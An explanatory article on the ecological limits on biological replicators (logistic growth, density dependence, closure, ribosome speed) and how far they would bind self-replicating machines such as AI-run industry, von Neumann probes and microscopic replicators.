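# Ecological limits on biological replicators, and whether they would bind self-replicating machines

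## Replicators, exponential growth and what a limit is

Every species can produce more offspring than it needs to replace itself, and a population that kept doing so would eventually cover the Earth, which none has done. Thomas Malthus argued at the start of the nineteenth century that growing populations must run out of resources, and Charles Darwin made the idea central to his theory of natural selection, as the University of Vermont's *Wildebeest in the Serengeti* recounts. Ecologists have since worked out much of what stops this growth, including predators, disease, competitors, and shortages of food and space. Since the 1940s, mathematicians, engineers and more recently economists have also described machines that could build more machines without human labour. Such machines would multiply by the same arithmetic as organisms, but whether the same limits would hold them back depends on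 what causes each limit.

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions. Gottschalk (2012), in *Discover the World of Microbes*, calculates what would happen if one cell kept dividing at that rate for 48 hours. That is 144 doublings, which would produce 2¹⁴⁴ cells, or about 10⁴³. Each cell weighs around 10⁻¹² grams, so the colony would weigh roughly 10²⁵ tonnes, more than a thousand times the Earth's 6 × 10²¹ tonnes. The bacteria would already outweigh the Earth a little after hour 44. At hour 36 they would have covered all land and ocean to a depth of one foot, according to the University of Texas' *Exponential Population Growth*.

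Real bacteria run short of nutrients within a few hours. Their waste builds up, division slows, and growth stops.

Slower copying would only delay the point at which a replicator's descendants weighed as much as the Earth. Starting from one bacterium, that takes about 132 doublings, so a cell that divided once a day would need a little over four months, and one that divided once a year would need 132 years. A replicator that starts larger needs fewer doublings, and an industry weighing a billion tonnes would need only about 42. Machines that copy themselves would therefore certainly meet some limit, but which one they would meet first, and how large they would be by then, are open questions.

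### What counts as a replicator

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word *replicator* for "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) traces this definition through his later work. Within biology, Dawkins applied the term only to genetic material. He excluded whole animals because sex takes organisms apart and reassembles them every generation, and because an organism cannot pass on changes to its own structure.

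Ecologists count animals and cells, however, and a comparison with machines needs a word that covers both. In the broader sense, a replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself, whether a cell, an animal, a space probe or a whole industry. It may need help to do so. DNA, for example, replicates only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery. A replicator's *closure* is how much of that help it can supply for itself, and this varies enormously.

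### Exponential and logistic growth

Let N be the number of replicators and r the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per individual per unit of time. For machines, r is units built minus units lost, per existing unit. If r stays constant, the population grows as

dN/dt = rN,

and a starting population N₀ reaches N₀eʳᵗ after time t. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by r (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). For the 20-minute bacterium, r is about 2.1 per hour.

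All the trouble comes from holding r constant however large N becomes. Suppose instead that each new individual makes life slightly worse for the rest, so that the birth rate falls and the death rate rises in a straight line as numbers grow. Growth per head is then r − αN, where α is the cost that each individual imposes on every other. It reaches zero when N = r/α. Ecologists call that number the carrying capacity, K. Putting K into the equation gives the logistic form:

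dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

Here are the two equations side by side for ten machines that can double every year (r = 0.693), with a carrying capacity of 1,000 in the logistic case.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic growth per machine per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 40 | 39 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 160 | 139 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 640 | 393 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 721 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 912 | 0.06 |
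| 12 | 40,960 | 976 | 0.02 |

For the first few years the two columns are hard to tell apart. We can learn a good deal about r from those years but almost nothing about K, which is a reason for caution about any forecast that extends early growth. The logistic population adds the most machines per year, about 173, when it is at half its carrying capacity. After that it keeps growing, but by less each year.

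The carrying capacity, K, depends on both the replicator and its environment, and it changes over time. The textbook chapter *Population Dynamics and Regulation* points out that in many places it is much lower in winter than in summer, and that a fire or a volcanic eruption can change it suddenly. The smooth approach to K is an idealisation too. *Weak signals, strong debates* (2024), a review of the statistics of population counts, notes that feedback from density can also produce cycles or chaos.

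### Limits that depend on density and limits that do not

A factor is density-dependent when its effect on each individual changes with how crowded the population is. Food is the clearest example, since a sparse population has plenty and a dense one competes for it. Infection and predation are often density-dependent too. A hard frost is density-independent if it kills the same fraction of a hundred insects as of a hundred thousand.

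Only density-dependent factors can hold a population at a ceiling. A hazard that destroys 20% of a population every year, whatever its size, cannot do this. The population still grows exponentially, just more slowly, if births exceed deaths, and it dies out if they fall short. It would stay level only if births matched deaths exactly, and a run of good or bad years would soon upset that balance. Ziebarth et al. (2010) state more generally that growth per head must fall as density rises to prevent unbounded expansion.

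Still, weather can explain most of the changes in population size that a naturalist observes. Davidson and Andrewartha counted thrips, tiny insects, on rose flowers from 1932 to 1946. *Populations have growth limits* describes a model based on temperature and rainfall that closely matched their counts. In 1954, Andrewartha and Birch argued that density was a poor predictor of growth in many populations, disputing the ecologist A. J. Nicholson's view that it regulated most of them. Ecologists still debate how much density regulates populations.

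How often studies find density dependence depends partly on the test they use. Brook and Bradshaw examined 1,198 populations and found evidence of it in 74.7% by one method, 93.9% by another, and only 30–50% by conventional significance tests. Gebreyohannes and Houlahan (2024), in *Weak evidence of density dependent population regulation*, used a harder test, asking whether models that include density predict future counts better than models that ignore it. They used more than 16,000 populations of birds, plants, fish, moths and other organisms, and in 13 of 14 datasets the models without density more often made the better predictions. Their two density-dependent models were simple (one was the logistic), so other density-dependent models might predict better.

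Feedback looks strong where it shows up in the counts. Herrando-Pérez, Delean and colleagues (2012), in *Strength of density feedback in census data*, measured it in the 772 of the same 1,198 species whose counts fitted a standard density-dependent model. When numbers rose roughly threefold, r fell by a median of 0.7 per year, which they describe as a 70% reduction in growth. That is enough to halve the factor by which a population multiplies over the following year. The feedback was weaker in mammals and stronger in insects and plants. Leaving out the species that did not fit the model probably makes the feedback look stronger than it is.

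These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because a census of 20 or 30 years mostly covers established populations. Those populations are already near their ceilings, where the effect of weather can easily outweigh that of crowding. Bacteria in fresh broth start far below their ceiling, as would a new kind of self-replicating machine.

### Speed, number and survival

A limit can act on the speed of copying, on the final number of copies, or on the survival of the line.

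The value of r determines how fast a population grows. A cell cannot divide faster than it can duplicate its contents, and a factory cannot produce robots until it is built. If r in the table were half as large, the machines would take twice as long to reach each size, but they would still end at 1,000.

The carrying capacity, K, sets the final population. Halving K leaves the early years almost unchanged and ends growth about one doubling sooner. A tenfold increase in K, for example from a rich new source of ore, allows only 3.3 more doublings.

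Survival is a separate matter, because a line can die out even when r is positive. Take a single machine that builds copies at a rate b and breaks down at a rate d, and suppose its copies do the same, independently of one another. Let q be the chance that the whole line eventually disappears. The next event is a breakdown with probability d/(b + d), which ends the line at once. Otherwise it is a new copy, and then two lines must both disappear, which happens with probability q². So

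q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d),

and when b is larger than d the solution is q = d/b. A machine that makes two copies for every breakdown has a healthy growth rate and a 50% chance of leaving no descendants at all in the long run. Ten such machines, starting together, have about a 0.1% chance of the same fate. Founders are vulnerable in a way that large populations are not, although a large population can still lose its line to a catastrophe or to accumulated copying errors. Survival over many generations is in fact part of how ecologists define a regulated population: in the definition by Hixon and colleagues that Colorado State University's *Mechanisms and evidence for density dependence* (2017) gives, its numbers fluctuate but stay above zero with high probability.

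One cause can act on more than one of these. Since K = r/α, a steady hazard that halves r also halves K, provided that α, the effect of crowding, stays the same. In the table, a loss of about 0.35 machines per machine per year would lower the ceiling from 1,000 to 500. The hazard is density-independent and could not create a ceiling by itself, but it can lower one that crowding has created. Course notes from Florida International University similarly distinguish *limitation*, which lowers growth per head, from *control*, which sets the equilibrium density, and add that a controlling factor need not be density-dependent.

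### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

It is not obvious that a machine can copy itself at all. A complete plan of the machine would seem to need a plan of the plan inside it, and so on forever. The mathematician John von Neumann showed a way out in a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*. The design has four parts:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
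- a copier, B, which duplicates any description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which runs the other two in order;
- a set of instructions, which describes A, B and C.

The controller first has the constructor read the instructions and build a new A, B and C. It then has the copier duplicate the instructions, inserts the duplicate into the new machine, and releases that machine. The offspring now has everything the parent had. The regress never starts because the machine copies the instructions as well as carrying them out, so they only need to describe the machinery, not themselves.

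Cells turned out to work in much the same way. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) match the constructor to the ribosomes, which build proteins, the copier to DNA polymerase, the controller to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and the instructions to DNA. The match is loose, and von Neumann had already remarked that a gene probably holds general cues, whereas the machine has a full description. If the instructions for von Neumann's machine also describe another device, each machine builds that device along with its offspring, which makes the replicator a general manufacturer.

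Von Neumann's machine sits in a reservoir where its elementary parts float in large numbers, so it never has to mine, refine or search for anything scarce. The history *From Idea to Reality* adds that the design made no provision for energy, fuel or repairing damage. The lecture therefore settled the logical question of self-replication without addressing its ecological limits. Von Neumann knew that the surroundings mattered a great deal, and held that it makes no sense to call an automaton fast or reliable without specifying the environment it operates in.

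### Three machine cases

The largest of the three is a self-replicating industry on Earth, in which AI directs mines, power plants, factories, chips and robots that together can build more of all of these without human labour. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that today's economy already makes nearly everything it needs except workers, and that the shortage of workers limits physical production. Once machines can do the work, the economy can manufacture its own workforce and use its output to build more capacity. Binder estimates that it would double about once a year. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automated production, in which machines can replicate, would raise growth dramatically.

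Such an industry is a replicator for the same reason a cell is, which is that its parts jointly produce more of every part. No single part has to copy itself. A welding arm cannot smelt copper or etch a chip, and neither a ribosome nor DNA polymerase can copy itself alone. The industry's mines and factories are the constructor, its computers copy the design files and software, and AI systems control the process. The industry does not have to split in two as a cell does, because the growth equation needs only a quantity that adds to itself in proportion to its size. Productive capacity meets this requirement as long as all the necessary kinds of capacity expand together. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* calculates the fastest rate at which that can happen if the economy reinvests all its output. This is known as the von Neumann growth rate, after the same mathematician.

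Present-day robot production is a poor guide to that rate because human workers still do much of the building. Production doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* examines how what buyers pay for a product is split between capital and labour, all the way down the supply chain. Labour's share is one measure of how far an industry is from full self-replication, at which point the share would be zero.

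A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. N is the number of separate probes, just as it is the number of individuals in an animal population. A probe may arrive alone, with no industry to replace a broken part, so the arithmetic of small founding populations applies fully to it.

The microscopic replicator is a hypothetical device about the size of a bacterium that assembles copies of itself from surrounding molecules. Of the three, it is the closest to a living cell in scale and surroundings, and it would have to get its materials from places where living cells already get theirs.

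To test whether a biological limit applies to each of these machines, we can find what causes the limit in organisms and ask whether that cause is present in the machine. Bacteria in a flask stop dividing when they run out of essential elements. Machines are also made of atoms, so this cause carries over, though the elements and quantities differ. Foxes keep rabbit numbers down because they get a meal from each rabbit they catch, but this doesn't show whether anything would gain by consuming a robot.

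## What a replicator cannot make for itself

Hardly any organism makes all of its own components. Human cells build thousands of different proteins, but people have to eat nine of the twenty amino acids that go into them. As Freitas and Merkle point out, people also have to get vitamin C from food, though most other vertebrates make their own. This kind of dependence evolves easily. A cell that gets a nutrient from its surroundings loses nothing when a mutation destroys the gene for making it, and may even grow faster because it no longer uses energy to make the nutrient.

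Some bacteria need so many outside nutrients that laboratories use them to measure those nutrients. To measure the vitamin B12 in a blood sample, a technician can add the sample to a broth that has everything *Lactobacillus* needs except B12, and then see how dense the bacteria become. The more B12 there is, the more the bacteria grow, and extra sugar makes no difference.

Other organisms depend on a living partner. Aphids feed on plant sap, which is poor in several amino acids, and bacteria called *Buchnera* that live inside the aphids' cells make up the shortfall. *Buchnera* has lost most of the genes that its free-living relatives have, and it cannot live anywhere else. Viruses are even more dependent, because they have no ribosomes to make proteins from their genetic instructions. In von Neumann's terms, a virus is a set of instructions without a constructor.

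The partner's numbers put a ceiling on the dependent species. Suppose that each partner can support at most h dependents. With P partners, the carrying capacity of the dependent population D is hP, and the logistic equation becomes

dD/dt = rD(1 − D/hP).

If P stays constant, D levels off at hP. If P grows at a steady rate g that is slower than r, the dependent population settles at a fraction 1 − g/r of its ceiling, hP, and then also grows at rate g. A species that could double every year, but whose partner grows by 3% a year, ends up at about 96% of its ceiling and growing by 3% a year, and its own r then makes little difference.

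### Closure in machines

Freitas and Merkle divide closure, the degree to which a machine can make itself, into several requirements:

- matter closure, meaning that the system can obtain and process all the materials it consists of;
- parts closure, meaning that it can make every one of its own components;
- energy closure, meaning that it can generate enough energy, in the right forms, to do the work;
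- information closure, meaning that it can direct every step of its own construction.

A closed system in this sense still takes in ore and sunlight from outside, but it collects them itself.

To copy itself, a factory needs the capacity to make enough of each part, and to make it quickly enough, as well as a method for making it. A factory falls short if it can make only half the ball bearings its copy needs, or if it takes ten years to make enough of them when everything else takes one.

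If a factory cannot make its own gears, its designers can add a gear-cutting machine, but that machine may contain kinds of part that are new to the factory. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), this process ends only if x, the average number of new kinds of part needed to make each existing kind, is less than 1. Otherwise the list of parts never ends, and no factory of that design can copy itself. If x is less than 1, a design that starts with 1,000 kinds of part needs a further 1,000x, then 1,000x² and so on, for a total of 1,000/(1 − x). The complete factory has 2,000 kinds of part if x is 0.5, and 10,000 if x is 0.9.

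We know that a finite list exists for industry as a whole, because the world's factories came from other factories. But people run those factories. Freitas and Merkle still count such an economy as self-replicating because it builds all of its own structure, whoever controls it. For an industry meant to expand without human labour, however, any labour it needs is an import. We also cannot infer from the whole economy how small a self-sufficient one could be. Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size was unknown.

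### When 5% comes from outside

Suppose an industry weighs 100,000 tonnes and could double every year. It makes 95% of each new machine by mass and imports the other 5% from a supplier that delivers 50,000 tonnes a year. Those deliveries are enough for 50,000/0.05, or one million, tonnes of new machinery a year.

For the first four years, the supply of imports does not limit growth, and the industry doubles each year to reach 1.6 million tonnes. Doubling again in the fifth year would take 80,000 tonnes of imports, but only 50,000 arrive. From then on, the industry adds only a million tonnes a year. After ten years it weighs 7.6 million tonnes, whereas a fully closed industry would weigh 102 million.

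Wear also caps the industry's size. If a tenth of the machinery breaks down each year and nobody can salvage the imported parts, growth stops at 10 million tonnes, because replacements then use up every delivery. In general the ceiling is I/(vd), where I is the yearly supply of imports, v is the imported share and d is the fraction of machinery lost each year. This ceiling is a carrying capacity set by the supplier. If deliveries grow by 3% a year, the industry eventually grows at the same rate, as the dependent species does.

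Raising closure from 95% to 99% raises the ceiling fivefold, or by 2.3 doublings. Only complete closure removes this particular ceiling. But a replicator with very low closure can multiply quickly while its imports are plentiful, so we cannot predict how much it will multiply from its closure alone.

### A lunar factory, a printer and a probe

The most ambitious attempt to design a fully closed machine came from a NASA summer study in 1980. A 1979 workshop had considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of equipment. According to Freitas and Merkle, the workshop estimated that ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years and self-replicating machinery less than 20. At the summer study, four participants formed a team to work out what self-replicating machinery might look like.

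*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory that would use only lunar soil and sunlight. Mining robots would strip the soil, a chemical plant would separate it into elements, and a fabrication section would cast and cut parts for other robots to assemble, all under a canopy of solar cells. The report assumed, as a trial figure, that the seed would take one year to make its own mass in new machinery.

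Freitas and Zachary then calculated how much soil this would take. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of new factory is the element's share of the factory, divided by its share of the soil and by the efficiency of extraction, which they assumed was 93%. An element that makes up 1% of the factory but only 0.1% of the soil requires almost 11 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Since the plant can extract all the elements from the same soil, the total needed is the largest amount required for any one element.

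A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The lunar design used only 18 elements and would need 45. In both cases, the first 90% of the mass would need only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram, and nearly all the digging would be for the last 10%. The calculation suggests that a factory could reduce the digging by using fewer elements or importing the last 5 or 10% of its mass.

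This was an argument for matter closure only. To prove parts closure, the team would have had to list every component and show that the factory could make enough of each within a year. An appendix to the study, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that compiling and checking such a list would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. The team instead estimated that the seed would have about a million parts, mostly familiar ones like bolts, springs and pipes, and that a casting robot could keep up by making a mould every 30 seconds. These estimates make parts closure plausible at best. The appendix also leaves out chip manufacture, except for a rough estimate that the necessary plant would have a mass of 7 tonnes. NASA's incoming leadership did not fund the project, and nobody has built the factory.

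RepRap, a much more modest machine that has been built, is a desktop 3D printer that makes many of its own plastic parts. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that there were about 4,500 of these printers after two and a half years. If all had descended from one machine, their number would have doubled about 12 times, or once every two and a half months.

The RepRap printer multiplied despite low closure. The project's website gives a figure of 70%, while a count of all the components in the first two models gives 48%. The printer cannot make its motors, its electronics or the steel rods of its frame, and people have to assemble it. Its designers rejected printing methods that need lasers or inkjet heads, because a printer was unlikely to be able to make either, and they required that any part it could not make be cheap and easy to buy. Apart from the motors and electronics,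 most of these parts came from ordinary hardware shops, according to *RepRap*. Like a *Lactobacillus* in rich broth, the printer relied on a plentiful supply of things it could not make, in its case steel rod, small motors and willing hobbyists. A few thousand printers came nowhere near exhausting that supply.

A spacecraft cannot count on its surroundings to supply the parts it cannot make. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a small probe that would mine asteroids and print copies of itself from metal powder and an organic binder. They estimate that it could replicate about 70% of its mass. A 70-kilogram probe would make 47 kilograms of each copy, including the mining arm, the printer's mechanical parts and the structural supports. The other 23 kilograms, including computers, sensors, radios and solar cells, would come from Earth.

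The first probe would have to carry the missing parts for all its descendants. Ten copies would need 230 kilograms of them, over three times the mass of the probe, and replication would stop when the store ran out. Borgue and Hein accept this limit because they aim to make exploration cheaper, and they expect savings on missions that need more than about a dozen probes. A von Neumann probe has to keep copying itself from star to star, so any gap in closure stops replication unless the probe can carry enough spares or get more from home.

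Information closure is also incomplete in their design. They thought the AI of 2020 was too weak to manage a large replicating system, so people on Earth would handle some of the navigation. This is now the most dated part of their analysis. The printers that can make electronics and solar cells were a different obstacle because each weighed more than 100 kilograms, which is more than the whole probe.

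### Why chips come last

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space concluded that factories there could make 90–96% of what they needed but could not copy themselves. Engineers call the remaining items "vitamin parts", and the usual candidates are ball bearings, precision instruments and, above all, microelectronics.

Chips weigh very little, so importing them adds little mass, but making them takes heavy equipment. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who notes that it takes many tons of machinery to produce a few ounces of chips. They put the ratio at around 35,000 to 1. A replicator that wants to stop importing a few kilograms of chips must therefore carry, and copy, a chip plant. The mass of the imports is thus a poor measure of how hard it would be to do without them, and a probe that is 99% closed by mass may still lack the parts that are hardest to make.

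The microscopic replicator might avoid this difficulty. Freitas and Merkle consider a proposed molecular arm of about 4 million atoms with only some 50 parts. An arm that built its own parts would be about 50 times as heavy as each one, and at a million atoms a second it could place its own mass in about four seconds. These are design figures for a device that does not exist, but they do show that the trouble with chips comes from using very large machines to make very small features. Cells, by contrast, build their finest structures with molecular machinery.

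### How much of the loop is closed in 2026

Factories worldwide operate about 5 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). They installed more than 600,000 in 2025, and the total rose by 9%, which implies that they retired roughly 190,000. In population terms, that is about 13 births and 4 deaths a year per hundred robots, and a doubling time of eight years. Most industrial robots are arms that weld, lift or assemble in a fixed place. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, so machines are taking over some of the carrying between workstations too.

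But these robots do not build one another without help. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a factory where robots would make other robots under 100 human supervisors. Fanuc aimed to quadruple output within five years with only 200 staff, less than a tenth of the number an ordinary factory would need. Such a plant automates much of the final assembly, but its steel, chips and electricity still come from other plants, and those plants and the mines that supply them need their own workers.

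The share of tasks that have been automated is therefore a poor measure of closure. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes asking how far output would fall if everyone in a sector stopped working. Cotra argues that in every major sector it would still fall by 100%. A modern farm needs far fewer workers than a medieval one, but its tractors and harvesters would stand idle with no workers at all. Cotra uses *adequacy* to mean the point at which machines alone could first produce something, however slowly. AI research may be close to adequacy, while the production of chips, power plants and robots has further to go.

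Chip factories are probably among the most automated plants. The journalist Timothy B. Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work there, and that the remaining staff are needed mainly when something goes wrong. Cotra has called for someone to map the whole chain and count the people each step still requires.

Humanoid robots could in principle fill many of the remaining jobs without a redesign of the workplace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra puts their production at thousands or tens of thousands and says they are not yet very useful. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* likewise describes them as under pressure to prove useful in real workplaces.

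### The dispute over self-sufficient AI

Cotra and Lee disagree about when machines will be able to replicate with no human help. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, mines and robots that sustain them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

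Lee and Cotra disagree first about whether robots are limited more by their bodies or their brains. Lee points to the human hand, which has a dense array of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, a harder task for a robot than dancing. Cotra thinks cognition is the larger obstacle, as it was for self-driving cars, and that better AI would let existing hardware do much more. Lee partly agrees, saying that plenty of cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after someone had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

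Repair seems to me a more serious problem for Cotra's forecast than hands.

A human body can work for decades and heal its own small injuries. Lee imagines a humanoid that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If nobody could repair such robots, each would have to produce more than one new robot a week for the population to grow. Lee also cites Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well six years earlier. The company has grown since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance labour and thin profits held them back. Cotra expects less delay in the AI industry, because its companies already automate their own work as fast as they can.

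Remote sites are a separate problem, because even if robots can do 99% of a job there, somebody has to be present for the rest. Lee argues that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine, and that the same is true of telephone poles, crawl spaces and logging camps. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people could support millions of robots. Lee thought not, and suggested tens of millions for a society in which AI made the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carried them out. He thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency.

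Much industrial knowledge is also missing from textbooks. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and manuals behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge before then, because automating chip production is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could do a new task badly at first and improve by trial and error. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, pointed out that the first argument is weaker for obscure suppliers far up the chain, where automation is less profitable. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can learn many kinds of work.

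If companies make 10,000 humanoids a year now and double their output annually, they will have built about 20 million after ten years. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems. Ten years would therefore barely be enough to replace them with humanoids, even if output doubles every year, the robots last, and each can do one person's work. Robots that work through the night could each replace more than one person, and specialised machines would do much of the work. But Lee doubts that today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of the trend, and each year until good enough ones appear delays the date by a year.

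Cotra also sees a route that doesn't require humanoid robots. Very capable AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological replicators, which could grow from common elements like carbon and oxygen. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades to develop. There is no production trend to base a forecast on.

Growth could be very fast well before either route is complete. Lee expects industry to automate 95–99% of many jobs and hire people for the remainder. If every job needed only 1% of the human labour it needs today, the same workforce could run an industry a hundred times as large (between six and seven doublings), provided people could get to where they were needed. The machines could not carry on without people, though, until the last 1% was automated too.

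## How fast organisms and industries can copy themselves

A replicator that can make all its own parts can grow no faster than it can make them. In *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth*, Belliveau, Chure and colleagues (2021) compared the main processes that might limit the growth of the bacterium *E. coli* and concluded that protein synthesis governs it. Ribosomes make protein and are partly made of protein themselves, so we can calculate how long a ribosome would need to copy its own protein.

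### The ribosome limit

The protein in one *E. coli* ribosome contains about 7,400 amino acids, and the fastest known ribosomes add about 20 amino acids a second, according to Mehta and Kondev's *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025). A ribosome would therefore take 7,400/20 = 370 seconds, or a little over six minutes, to copy its own protein. A cell made only of ribosomal protein and supplied with ready-made amino acids would double in about that time. BioNumbers' *Rule of thumb for fastest theoretical replication time* gives eight minutes, based on a slower speed of 15 amino acids a second, with the caveat that such an estimate may be off by a factor of two or three.

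Ribosomes that shared the work could double slightly faster, because new ones could start working before each old one had finished a full copy. In the ideal case, every ribosome adds 1/370 of a ribosome per second, so r is 1/370 and the doubling time is 0.693 × 370, or 256 seconds. The same factor of 0.693 applies to factories.

*Vibrio natriegens*, the fastest-growing bacterium known, doubles in about ten minutes. *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes, about three times as long as the lower limit set by the time a bare ribosome would take to copy itself. BioNumbers describes *E. coli* as exceedingly close to that limit, while *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* describes it as far away.

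A cell takes longer to duplicate its protein than a ribosome takes to duplicate its own, mainly because ribosomes also have to make all the cell's other proteins. *A Minimalistic Resource Allocation Model to Explain Ubiquitous Increase in Protein Expression* gives the time to duplicate a total of P amino acids as about P/(ηR) seconds, for a cell with R working ribosomes that each add η amino acids a second. If a third of the cell's protein is in its ribosomes, duplication takes three times the 370 seconds a ribosome needs to make its own protein, or about 18 minutes.

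Abner, Šverns and colleagues (2023), in *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems*, modelled how quickly a cell can copy itself by starting with ribosomal protein alone and adding the other parts in stages. The protein alone doubled in 362 seconds. Adding enzymes to make amino acids raised the time to 962 seconds, and adding RNA and the machinery for making it raised it to 1,127. Membrane proteins and an energy supply more than doubled that. The complete model cell, including DNA, needed 2,474 seconds, or 41 minutes. But a cell that could import its amino acids and other building blocks needed only 936 seconds, less than 16 minutes.

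Closure therefore slows replication. A cell that makes its own building blocks must also copy the equipment for making them, which more than doubles its replication time in this model. Growth also slows as the number of different kinds of component increases, but size matters much less. In Abner and colleagues' simpler models, a cell with ten thousand ribosomes doubles exactly as fast as a cell with one, because it has ten thousand times as many ribosomes to do ten thousand times as much work.

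Physics does not limit replicators to the ribosome's speed of 20 amino acids a second. Mehta and Kondev tried to derive the shortest possible doubling time from fundamental constants. Their result depends on the energy barrier a chemical reaction has to cross, because the reaction's rate falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. Their formula gives a minimum doubling time of 10 seconds for a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts, 480 seconds for 0.5 electronvolts, and about 3,000 years for 1 electronvolt. All three barriers are realistic for common reactions, so we cannot use the formula to work out how fast a differently designed replicator might be.

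### Overlapping rounds of copying

*E. coli* needs about 40 minutes to copy its DNA, but it can divide every 20 because it starts each round of copying before the last one has finished. A newborn cell therefore inherits DNA that is already partly copied for its own daughters. Jun, Si and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology*, compare this to a production line that takes on a new order before completing the previous one. Ribosomes also overlap their work. *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) estimates that a new ribosome takes about six minutes to assemble itself when the cell doubles every 21 minutes. During that time, existing ribosomes can begin making the next batch of proteins.

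A long construction time therefore does not rule out a short doubling time, though it does slow growth. Suppose that each working unit starts k new units a year, and that a new unit takes L years to become useful. The units that enter service today date from L years ago, when the population was smaller by a factor of e⁻ʳᴸ. So

r = k e⁻ʳᴸ.

Jun and colleagues use an equation of this form for cells, and it works equally well for factories. With a delay of one year, a k of 0.8 gives a growth rate of 0.49 a year, and a k of 8 gives 1.6. Making machines ten times as productive raises the growth rate only 3.3 times, because the delay stays the same.

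### Doubling times and body size

Growth rates in nature vary enormously, even under good conditions.

| Organism | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | 10 minutes |
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes |
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | 2 hours |
| Fruit fly | a few days |
| Rat | 6 weeks |

Poor conditions can make these times much longer. Mehta and Kondev cite bacteria in the deep-sea crust that probably take years to double because they get so little energy.

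Across species, the maximum population growth rate falls roughly as body mass to the power −1/4. A species whose members are 16 times as heavy grows in number about half as fast, and one whose members are 10,000 times as heavy about a tenth as fast. The usual explanation is that an animal's energy use rises only as mass to the power 3/4, so larger animals use less energy per gram. If a gram of new tissue takes about the same energy to build in every species, larger animals take longer to build a copy of themselves. Biologists still argue about why energy use follows this pattern and how exact the exponent is.

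The rule works well for flies and rats. A rat weighs about 300,000 times as much as a fruit fly, and the fourth root of 300,000 is about 23. If flies double every two days, rats should take about 47 days, which is close to the actual six weeks. The rule is far off for elephants, because scaling up from rats gives a doubling time of about 15 months, but elephant herds grow by at most about 7% a year and so take at least ten years to double.

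We cannot use the rule to predict an industry's growth rate from its total mass, because an industry is more like a population than a single body. Ten identical steelworks can double in the same time as one. But the size of the individual machines may matter. If a machine shrinks tenfold in every dimension and its parts still move at the same speed, they have a tenth as far to travel and can complete ten times as many operations a second. Each operation handles a thousandth as much material, but the machine also weighs a thousandth as much, so it processes its own weight in a tenth of the time. This favours microscopic replicators, although some machinery, such as motors and ovens, follows different scaling rules.

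### Payback time

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to build and delivers 10 MJ a day. It delivers as much energy as it took to build in ten days, which is called its energy payback time. If all the energy from such panels goes into building more, each panel provides enough for a tenth of a new one each day, so the growth rate r is at most 0.1 a day. In general, an energy payback time of T limits r to 1/T.

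A single panel would need the full ten days to collect enough energy to make its first copy. A large field pools its energy and puts each new panel to work immediately, so it doubles in 0.693 × 10, or about seven days. For the same reason, ribosomes that share their work could double in 256 seconds instead of 370. If 1% of the panels wear out each day, the growth rate r falls from 0.1 to 0.09 per day.

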